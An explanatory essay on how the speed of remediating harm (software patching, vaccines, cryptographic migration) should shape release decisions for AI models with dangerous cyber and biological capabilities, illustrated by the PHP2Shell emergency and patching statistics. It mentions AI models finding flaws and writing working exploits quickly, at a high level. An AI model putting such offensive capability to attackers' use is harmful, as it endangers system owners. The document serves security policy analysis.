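# How the speed of repairing harm should shape the release of dangerous AI capabilities

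## What a release decision is and what counts as remediation

Some AI models can find weaknesses in software, and some can help with advanced work in biology and chemistry. Attackers can use the same help, and some of the harms they could cause can be countered much faster than others. When a browser maker learns of a flaw, its engineers write a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and most copies of the browser install it automatically. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing an AI model built by Anthropic, according to that company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). When a new virus begins to spread, people stay exposed until researchers develop a vaccine, factories produce it and enough people take it. A toxic chemical can injure within minutes, so any treatment has to be close at hand already.

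Companies that develop AI models with dangerous capabilities decide when to release those capabilities and to whom. Should they wait longer, or require stronger protections, when the harm would take longer to counter? The answer depends partly on what "releasing a model" and "countering a harm" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### Dangerous capabilities and forms of release

The debate is mostly about frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks and that match or exceed the best of their day. Other developers soon catch up with any frontier model, and a capability that one company has today will probably be available later for anyone to use without restrictions. A capability's lead time is the time between its first appearance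 and its wide availability without safeguards. Defenders have roughly that long to prepare.

A capability is dangerous to the extent that it makes a difference to someone who wants to do harm. Anthropic calls this difference uplift, meaning information or advice that helps a malicious actor cause serious harm and that the actor could not have got from another source, such as a search engine. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI companies, distinguishes two forms of it. A model can lower the barriers to entry so that more people can attack, or it can increase the damage an attack does. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little danger, however alarming its answers look, because attackers can already get the textbook. Most of the relevant abilities are also dual-use. A model that finds a vulnerability in a program is as useful to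 the maintainer who wants to fix it as to the intruder who wants to exploit it, so a restriction hinders both.

Developers turn such judgements into rules using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. Bengio and colleagues describe these rules as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes measures it named beforehand if tests show that a model has reached the threshold. They count twelve companies that published or updated such commitments in 2025. A threshold concerns what the model can do, but the amount of harm also depends on other things, including the number of attackers and how well everyone else can respond. A "stricter" threshold can mean either that a lower level of ability triggers the rule or that the rule requires more once triggered.

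Between keeping a model secret and giving it away lies a range of options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For dangerous abilities four arrangements matter most:

- Internal use, where only the developer's own staff run the model. Some risk remains, because intruders may steal the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.
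- Trusted access, where vetted users only, such as software maintainers or biomedical researchers, get abilities that the developer withholds from everyone else.
- General access with safeguards, where any customer can use the model on the developer's servers. Safeguards are measures that keep a released model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, checking accounts, or running classifiers (separate AI systems that detect misuse).
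- Open weights, where anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

One model can go out in several of these forms at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model. On the same day it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations doing biomedical research can now also apply for the less restricted version. So a release decision is a set of decisions about which people get which abilities. The developer can reverse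 these decisions while the model runs on its servers, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to both June models and later restored it.

In a staged release, some users, usually defenders, get the model before others. OpenAI staged an early release by model size instead, publishing its language model GPT-2 in four successively larger versions over nine months of 2019 while it studied possible misuse. Staging works only while the developer keeps control of the weights. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

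### The four steps of remediation

Remediation has the same four steps in every domain: someone detects the threat, someone develops a fix, suppliers deliver it, and the people exposed (or the owners of exposed systems) adopt it. In medicine the fix is a medical countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug, antidote or test used against a biological or chemical threat.

| Step | Browser flaw | Epidemic | Poisoning |
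|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A researcher, an AI model or a victim finds the flaw | Doctors and laboratories notice unusual illness and identify its cause | People fall ill, and responders recognise the type of poison |
| Develop | Engineers write and test a patch | Researchers develop a countermeasure and run trials | No time for this: responders depend on treatments that exist already |
| Deliver | The maker's servers send out the update | Factories produce doses and health services distribute them | Emergency services bring stocks to the victims |
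| Adopt | The browser installs the update and restarts | People agree to take the countermeasure | Staff give the treatment in time |

Remediation time is the time from the first sign of a threat until most of those exposed are protected, including delivery and uptake. For a single threat, it is roughly the sum of the four steps minus any overlap, so the longest step largely determines the total. In an invented example, a software flaw takes two days to detect, the patch takes five days to write and one to send out, and it takes another ninety days for most owners to install it, for a total of 98 days. Using AI tools to write the patch in one day rather than five would cut the total to 94 days. Halving the installation time instead would cut it to 53.

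The slowest step matters even more when threats arrive in a steady stream, because it limits how many fixes get through per week, and speeding up an earlier step only lengthens the queue. Something like this happened in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about fifty partners early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company wrote in May 2026 that progress used to be limited by finding flaws and was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects, 75 had a patch. That figure probably understates the repairs, since the count came early and missed some fixes that maintainers made without an announcement. But several maintainers told the company that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The gap had not closed by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months,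 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security firm, found 217 items marked as fixed among 37,966 findings, although Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project and not what partners quietly repair in their own products.

Remediation time therefore depends on institutions as much as on the threat. Anthropic notes that firms repairing their own code work faster than open-source projects, where a fix usually requires volunteers and a coordinated disclosure. Countries with strong health services must likewise repair harm faster than countries with weak ones. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes tracking such differences with measurable indicators of how well a society can cope with shocks from advanced AI. Any single figure for a domain's remediation time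 is an average over very unequal places.

A fix protects people only once it is in use. In October 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Brotli, a widely used component for compressing data, although corrected versions of Node.js, a popular program for running web services, were already out. Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, urged users to install them at once. Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where to look. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Vaccine doses in a warehouse also protect nobody, though they don't help attackers as a published fix can.

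The exposure window is the period in which an attack can succeed because the fix does not exist or has not been applied. It can open well before the remediation clock starts, since attackers may know of a flaw before defenders do. (Specialists call a flaw a zero-day if no patch exists when attackers learn of it.) The window closes separately for each person or machine, and the share that never gets the fix is the unfixed remainder. A domain can have a short remediation time and a large unfixed remainder, for example if three quarters of systems update within a week and the rest never do.

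### Prevention, defence and repair of damage

Remediation is one of many ways to reduce harm from AI, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) helps distinguish them. It describes harm as a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, the capability diffuses to users, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Release decisions act on diffusion. Adaptation is the paper's term for what society does further along the chain, with the available capabilities held fixed, and it comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. Defence keeps harmful use from causing the initial harm. Remedy limits the impact after the initial harm has happened.

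One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. International agreements that make prosecution more likely count as avoidance. Finding and patching security flaws in the grid's software is defence. Backup power in hospitals, compensation for victims and drills for restarting the grid are remedies.

Remediation here is mostly what Bernardi and colleagues call defence, despite its similarity to their term "remedy". The boundary between defence and remedy depends on what one takes the initial harm to be, and they grant that one can map the same case onto their chain in several equally valid ways. If the initial harm of an epidemic is the first outbreak, every later vaccination is a remedy. If it is each person's infection, vaccination is defence. Bengio and colleagues sort measures into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to a shock. They put stockpiles of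 vaccines and antibiotics under recovery, but count finding and patching software weaknesses before an attack as resistance. Comparing speed across domains requires one rule for all of them, and the most workable is to treat the initial harm as injury to one person or a break-in at one system. A patch or a vaccine then protects people or systems not yet harmed, and it counts as remediation even if others have already been harmed. An antidote is harder to classify because it acts after the poison has entered the body, but it is reasonable to count it when it comes early enough to prevent serious injury.

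This definition excludes rebuilding a wiped computer from backups and caring for survivors, because they repair damage already done and leave the next target as exposed as before. It also excludes prevention, such as prosecuting offenders or screening orders for synthetic DNA, because prevention works before a particular threat has appeared. Preparation can still shorten remediation. For example, a stockpile that a government bought years ago removes the development step from the response to the next emergency.

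This kind of adjustment can take a long time. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the scheme, compares it to how societies adapted to cars. After decades of mass motoring, road deaths began to fall only around 1970, as seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving spread, even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

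### Four properties that are not remediation time

Harms that take a long time to counter often have other alarming features, and an argument about speed of repair can actually depend on those features instead. Four of these features need separate treatment.

How fast harm begins is different from how fast it can be remediated. A poison can injure within minutes, while an infection usually takes days to make someone ill. Fast onset makes remediation less useful to the first victims, but it does not determine how long a fix would take to reach everyone else. A chemical release may be over before any response starts, leaving little to remediate.

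The damage from delay also depends on whether the harm spreads by itself. Infectious diseases and computer worms do, but a poison affects only those who come into contact with it. If the harm spreads by itself, each day of delay can do more damage than the day before. Otherwise, the damage from delay depends on how often attackers strike again.

The size of the possible harm also matters. A flaw in an obscure program may go unpatched for years and do little damage because few people use the program, while a flaw in a component that much of the internet relies on can do serious damage within hours.

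Finally, some harm is permanent. A patch can close a security hole within hours of a theft, but the thief keeps the stolen data, and no later vaccine helps those who have died. Other harm can be repaired even before the hole is closed. A ransomware gang may exploit a hole that stays open for months, but victims who kept backups can still restore their files.

The European Commission's chapter comes close to these distinctions in its list of six traits that contribute to systemic risk. The list includes risks that materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations", risks that set off chain reactions, and risks that let a small number of actors cause disproportionate damage. But its entry on reversibility covers both permanent changes and changes that take extraordinary time "to remediate", where "remediate" means to undo damage. None of the six traits is the time it takes to develop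 a fix and get it to the people who need it.

In practice, these properties occur together. A severe epidemic spreads by itself, can grow very large, kills people and takes a long time to counter, so we cannot tell from intuition alone which of these features justifies special caution about biological abilities. Software allows a cleaner comparison because the same flaw can exist in a browser that updates itself overnight and in a factory controller that engineers can patch only during a planned shutdown, and the attack may work equally fast on both.

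## How fast ordinary software gets patched

For ordinary software such as browsers, websites and office servers, remediation time depends mostly on who installs the patch. A program that updates itself can be safe within hours of a release. Company networks usually take weeks. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found a median of 43 days in 2025 to finish patching a flaw that attackers had already used somewhere, and in three cases out of four the organisation had not finished. (Cryptography and the software built into machinery can take years.)

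Several people who dealt with an emergency in October 2026 published dated accounts of it, so we can follow one flaw from start to finish. The flaw was in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and it let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

### A flaw in PHP, from discovery to patch

In 2024, while fixing an issue found in an audit by the security firm Quarkslab, a PHP developer noticed a problem in how the language handles a request that runs out of memory. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people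 maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation has since called the delay a structural failure.

The flaw became urgent on 11 August 2026, when Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported a working attack based on the memory problem. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported a further line of attack on 24 August. Three groups reported the flaw within two weeks, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too.

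After a report like this, the maintainers try to reproduce the attack, judge how serious it is and agree on a publication date with whoever sent it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) includes a sample reply in which maintainers ask for up to two weeks for a first assessment, since many of them do this work in their spare time. The number of reports also slows them down. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) counted 15 flaws published by the team since 1 July, against 106 reports closed because they were harmless, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, with a backlog still waiting. AI tools have made reports easy to write, but ruling out a false report takes the team as long as confirming a real one.

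In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) reports that the team opened a formal advisory on 27 August, put the fix up for review on 25 September and finished the code on 18 October. The fix touched 390 files because so much of PHP relied on the old behaviour.

Release is a separate step for software like PHP because many owners get it from a hosting company or from the makers of their operating system, who need time to turn the patch into an installable package. So the team gave distributors the patch in advance, under an agreement to keep it secret until Thursday 22 October.

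PHP released a patch on 21 October, 71 days after Calif reported the flaw. The fix went up for review after 45 days, took another 23 to finish and was published three days later. Under a strict reading of "remediation time", the count starts at the first sign of the flaw in 2024 and comes to about two years. That is roughly how long the hole stayed open after PHP's own developers first came across it, but the 71 days are a better guide to how fast a small team can patch a flaw once it knows the flaw is dangerous.

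### The leak and the emergency release

The secret got out two days early, at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, when the catalogue numbers of the memory flaw and a second, related flaw began to circulate online. Screenshots of an attack tool named PHP2Shell also spread, and the whole affair became known by that name. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had published a video of its attack by mistake and that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation looked at several supposed attack programs that evening and found none that worked. PHP moved the release forward to Wednesday, and the foundation argued that it could not go faster because the packaging was unfinished.

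Some attackers may have been trying to exploit the flaws before the patch came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the security firm OffSeq's record of the first two days, logs the first suspicious request to its decoy servers at 21:57 UTC on Tuesday, about sixteen hours before the patch. These attempts don't show that anyone broke in, and no attack on OffSeq's decoys could have succeeded.

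Early on Wednesday 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard, which had the patch under embargo, published it to its own users. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. The foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. If the attacks were real, both sides have a point, because Chainguard's users got protection sooner but everyone else was put at some additional risk.

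PHP published the patch at about 14:00 UTC that day. The release depended on very few people. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes a developer pushing out the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) names a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who prepared installable packages.

Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. This closes the exposure window at once, but users lose the service. Owners who kept their sites online looked for stopgaps. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the advice they got, including two settings to change and a PHP developer's warning that only the patch would help. The most repeated tip was to switch off one upload feature, but according to Daubois, that helped only against the second flaw.

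Installing the patch was harder than it sounds. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to check that it was installed. That check is easy to get wrong. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) explains that PHP's version number can wrongly suggest that a server is patched or that it isn't. For example, a fully patched server on Ubuntu 24.04, a common operating system, still shows an old number.

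Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass attacks began shortly after the patch's release, although OffSeq's decoys saw only nine source addresses in their first 48 hours. On 23 October PHP warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code. It affected only unusual configurations, so the project left the fix for its next routine release and told owners to switch off a feature in the meantime (The Hacker News, 2026).

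By the end of the month the damage looked small. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks, and the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is similar. There were probably some victims, since a threat summary by OffSeq lists compromised Palo Alto Networks devices, though without details. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the limited damage, because the rush to patch and the shutdowns may have prevented more.

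It is unclear how many servers now have the patch, and misleading version numbers make them hard to count from outside. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) on versions the project no longer supports. OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three of these old versions, but someone has to build and install them. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. If that is right, attentive owners fix PHP quickly, but about half of the vulnerable systems will stay unfixed.

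### Automatic updates and company networks

Most of this delay disappears where a few organisations control the updates. A cloud provider runs the software on its own servers, so one repair protects every customer without their having to do anything. Browsers and phones come close to this because they mostly update themselves.

Websites fall in between. cPanel is a control panel that hosting companies use to manage their customers' sites, and a flaw that became known in April 2026 let attackers past its login. According to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940*, the company had updates ready about 28 hours after it confirmed a report, and by its own count over 98% of servers now run an updated version. webhosting.today (2026) tracked an outside measure, the number of addresses that attackers had probably compromised, which fell from 44,000 on 30 April to about 2,000 on 4 May as the big hosting companies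 finished patching.

A quick response like this does not shorten the time a flaw is exploited before it is publicly disclosed. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that one hosting company saw attempts to exploit the cPanel flaw as early as 23 February, 64 days before the public advisory, though the outlet notes that this does not fully fit other public statements. Systems may therefore have been exposed for more than two months, even though most of the repair took about a week.

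Owners can also get temporary protection while they wait for an update. WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, fixed a critical flaw on 17 July 2026. Wordfence, a firm that sells a firewall for WordPress, released a rule against the attack the same day. A firewall rule blocks an attack without removing the flaw, and in its account, *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), Wordfence still told owners to check that the update had reached their site.

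Company networks have none of these advantages. A large firm runs thousands of programs from many suppliers on machines that different departments look after. Staff have to find out which of them contain the flaw, then test the patch, get approval and wait until they are allowed to restart the system. Some of this caution is sensible, because a firm that installs every update immediately is safer from attackers but more exposed to its suppliers' mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines.

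### What the 43 days measure

The best evidence on company networks comes from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose main findings appear in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Verizon looked at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Organisations have the most reason to patch these quickly, so they probably do worse at patching the rest.

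In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They fixed 58% on only some machines and left 16% unfixed. The median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43.

The median of 43 days almost certainly covers only the flaws that were fully patched. Three quarters were not, so the median for all flaws would lie somewhere beyond the end of the data. The figure therefore makes organisations look faster than they are, and it does not mean that half of all dangerous flaws are gone after six weeks.

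In another respect, the figure makes them look slower than they are, because a flaw counts as fully patched only when the last affected machine is patched. If a company patches 900 of its 1,000 vulnerable computers in the first week but doesn't patch the last one, a forgotten laptop, until day 43, its time to full patching is 43 days.

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that, by this count, the median time from detection to repair was nine days, the same as the year before. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines still had it, compared with 27% a year earlier. About 9% remained open with no prospect of repair. Qualys's count is more useful for estimating harm if an attacker gains something from each machine separately,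 while Verizon's is more useful if one open machine lets an intruder into the whole network, as is often the case in companies.

Both counts leave out home users and organisations that don't use scanning tools. Those organisations are probably slower to patch. An unpatched machine counts as open even if a firewall protects it, and a patched machine counts as safe even if an intruder got in before the patch and is still there.

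According to Abbasi, the results got worse because organisations had much more to do, though they worked as fast as before. The number of listed flaws on scanned machines grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations repaired more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the backlog after four weeks still grew from 31 million to 184 million. Qualys sells tools for automating this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and part of the growth may come from a longer catalogue and more scanning. But Verizon's figures also show a growing workload. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11.

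Tenable, another company that contributed data, sorted the flaws by type of product in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). It found that more than half of the affected machines lacked the fix in nearly every category, with programming tools doing worst.

### How attackers can be faster than zero days

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, measures "time to exploit", the time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Its annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, gives a mean of minus seven days, so on average the first known exploitation came a week before the patch.

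Time to exploit is negative when attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, which makes the flaw a zero-day. If the attempt Amazon recorded was a real attack, PHP2Shell's time to exploit is minus four days. The cPanel flaw's would be minus 64 days. Mandiant's figure for 2018 and 2019 was 63 days, so the change since then is very large.

The mean can fall a week before the patch even if most attacks come after it, because a few very early attacks can pull it down. For example, if attackers first exploit one flaw 64 days before its patch and four others one, three, five and ten days after theirs, the mean is minus nine days, even though the patch came first in four of the five cases. The mean also excludes flaws that attackers never exploit, which are the majority.

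VulnCheck found that in 2025 attackers had exploited about 29% of the flaws in its catalogue of exploited flaws on or before the day the flaw was published, up from about 24% in 2024. Even installing a patch instantly would have been too late for the first victims of these flaws. Owners had at least some time in which a patch could protect them from the remaining 71% or so, which means the speed of installation still matters for most exploited flaws.

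These four figures measure different things, as the table shows, so we can't subtract one from another to get the length of the exposure window.

| Source | Counted for | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Each flaw in each organisation | Last affected machine patched | Median 43 days |
| Qualys, in Abbasi | Each flaw on each machine | That machine patched | Median 9 days |
| Mandiant | Each exploited flaw | First exploitation, relative to the patch | Mean −7 days |
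| VulnCheck | Each exploited flaw | First exploitation, relative to publication | About 29% on or before the day |

Still, they agree that attackers have become faster while companies have not, and Verizon's data on breaches shows the consequences. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches whose starting point Verizon could identify, up from 20%. Stolen passwords, which used to be the most common way in, fell to 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

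Verizon has given two rather different answers about how much of this is due to AI. In its announcement, which IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes, the company wrote that AI was cutting the time defenders have from months to hours. The report itself says, more cautiously, that AI mostly helps attackers automate techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The cautious version fits the data better, but those data end in October 2025, before the models that found so many flaws in 2026. Verizon also warned that the assessment might soon be obsolete.

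### Why faster patch writing need not mean faster installation

AI has also made patches much faster to write. The clearest measurements come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws in real open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 of them, about 77%, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and the average task cost about 152 dollars.

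By 2026 maintainers were using far stronger models in their daily work. PHP's security team had trusted access to two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Daubois says the team uses Daybreak Red to check whether a reported attack works and to find reports that share a cause. A person still decides how serious each flaw is and writes or reviews every patch.

The PHP flaw was harder than a typical competition task because the team had to choose a fix that was acceptable to the rest of the web. If AI had cut the 23 days between the first and last versions of the fix to one, the time from report to release would have fallen from 71 days to 49. Faster programming would not have ended the stalemate of 2024, when the team had several possible fixes and could not choose between them. AI might have helped the team decide by building all of them and testing which add-ons each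 one broke.

If patches arrive faster, companies that already install them too slowly will have a longer backlog. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy in which prices rise but output doesn't, because reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them isn't growing. Some programmes that paid researchers for reports have closed because they couldn't handle the volume. Maintainers also ran into this limit on repair capacity during Project Glasswing.

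Abbasi proposes automating installation too, with systems that check which machines are at risk and patch them without waiting for a person. This would shorten the slowest step, and it already works for browsers. It is harder where a bad patch can stop a factory or a hospital, because software would have to make a decision that companies now make through tests and approvals. Automated testing could reduce that risk, but somebody would still have to accept the remaining chance of an outage.

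The patching workload does not ease after an emergency, either. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP had set a date for fixing the flaw it had left for a routine release four weeks earlier, in October. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP released patches for seven critical flaws that same day. One of these patches was needed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete, so even owners who had patched within hours had to patch again.

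## Software that takes years to fix

Some software takes far longer to repair than it took to vaccinate people against the new coronavirus. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine in 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence became available, though most people got a dose later. It took twelve years to remove one broken cryptographic method from web browsers, and many hospital pumps and factory controllers still have flaws years after the patch came out. A model that is good at attacking software can therefore cause harm that owners repair overnight or harm that lasts longer than an epidemic.

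### How a cryptographic migration works

Cryptography has two main uses on the internet. Key establishment lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line so they can encrypt what they send each other. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or made a software update. Much of both relies on RSA, a method from the 1970s that is safe only as long as nobody can quickly factor very large numbers into primes.

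If somebody finds a fast way to factor, there is no programming mistake to correct. The programs work as their makers intended, and all of them have to change to a method based on different mathematics. Governments had already begun such a migration because a large quantum computer could break RSA. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The migration has five steps:

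1. **A new standard.** Cryptographers propose methods and spend years trying to break each other's. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.
2. **New libraries.** Most programs borrow their cryptography from shared code. OpenSSL, one of the most common libraries, added the new methods in April 2025, and the makers of each program then have to adopt the new version.
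3. **New hardware.** Many bank cards, security chips and controllers have their cryptography built in, so the owner has to buy new ones.
4. **New certificates.** A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website or device. The organisations that issue certificates need new keys, and every browser and device has to learn to trust them.
5. **New counterparts.** A bank can't use the new method with a customer whose phone supports only the old one, so most systems run both for years.

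The migration ends only when owners switch off the old method. This matters most for signatures, because a computer that still accepts the old method will accept a forged signature, even if every honest sender has switched to the new method.

Many organisations don't know where they use cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) advises owners to make an inventory, modernise their certificate systems and deal with equipment they can't patch. AI can help with the inventory and the programming, but a company that finishes early still has to wait for its customers and suppliers.

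### Past migrations and current deadlines

SHA-1 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and digital signatures rely on no two files having the same fingerprint. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed how to find two files that do, with much less work than SHA-1's designers intended. A replacement, SHA-2, had been a US standard since 2002, but the major browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates until 2017. That year, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual pair of matching files. NIST wants the government to stop using SHA-1 entirely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the 2005 result.

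Some of this delay came from devices that had to work with the new certificates. In 2016 the payments company Worldpay needed an exception to the ban on new SHA-1 certificates because about 10,000 of its card terminals couldn't handle anything newer.

An older cipher, DES, stayed in use after a practical attack on it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST withdrew DES in 2005 and allowed a strengthened version, which applies DES three times, until the end of 2023.

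Current plans for the post-quantum migration are faster, at least on paper. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026). The previous US target, 2035, came from a 2022 memorandum (The Hacker News, 2026). Britain and the European Union set their dates in 2025, and two AI companies announced theirs in December 2026.

| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | From 1 January 2027 |
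| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key establishment in their most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| European Union | High-risk uses, then as many others as feasible | End of 2030, then 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Highest priorities, then everything | 2031, then 2035 |

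The two AI companies gave themselves about seven months, while federal agencies have more than four years. A company that writes and runs most of its own software can do several of the five steps itself, much as a cloud provider can patch faster than its customers. The federal deadlines also leave out less important systems, and the order only starts the rulemaking for contractors. If SHA-1 is any guide, some old equipment will remain in use long after every date in the table.

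### Why a later fix can't protect copied data

An attacker who records encrypted traffic today can keep it until somebody finds a way to read it. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA warned in December that adversaries are already doing it.

When a computer encrypts a file, it typically uses a fast cipher with a random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's RSA key and stores the two together. An attacker who copies both parts needs only the recipient's private key to read the file. If the owner later switches to a post-quantum method, the change affects only files encrypted from then on. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) demonstrates this with a small program in which a file encrypted before the switch still opens with its original RSA key. Re-encrypting the owner's copy would not change the attacker's copy.

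The mathematician Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline into an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years until migration is complete and *z* the years until attackers can break the old method. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, its migration takes four years, and the attack arrives in eight. The hospital finishes migrating four years before the attack, but a record it sends just before then must stay secret until year 14, and an attacker who copied it can read it from year 8. To protect all its records, the hospital would have had to finish migrating two years ago.

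The exposure window for confidential data therefore opens years before anyone can carry out the attack. Owners can make some copied secrets worthless, for example by changing a password, but they can't change a medical history. This problem is smaller for signatures, because a forger needs someone who still accepts the old method. That is probably why the US order puts key establishment a year ahead of signatures.

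### What AI found in 2026

A weakness is easiest to deal with when it is found before anyone depends on the method. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was still evaluating. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview worked largely alone for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved the method's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the method, and no one had to migrate to a replacement.

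The attack was quick to confirm because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered keys. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that smaller improvements are harder to check, as with Anthropic's attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Even when a computer has checked a proof, experts have to make sure it proves the right statement.

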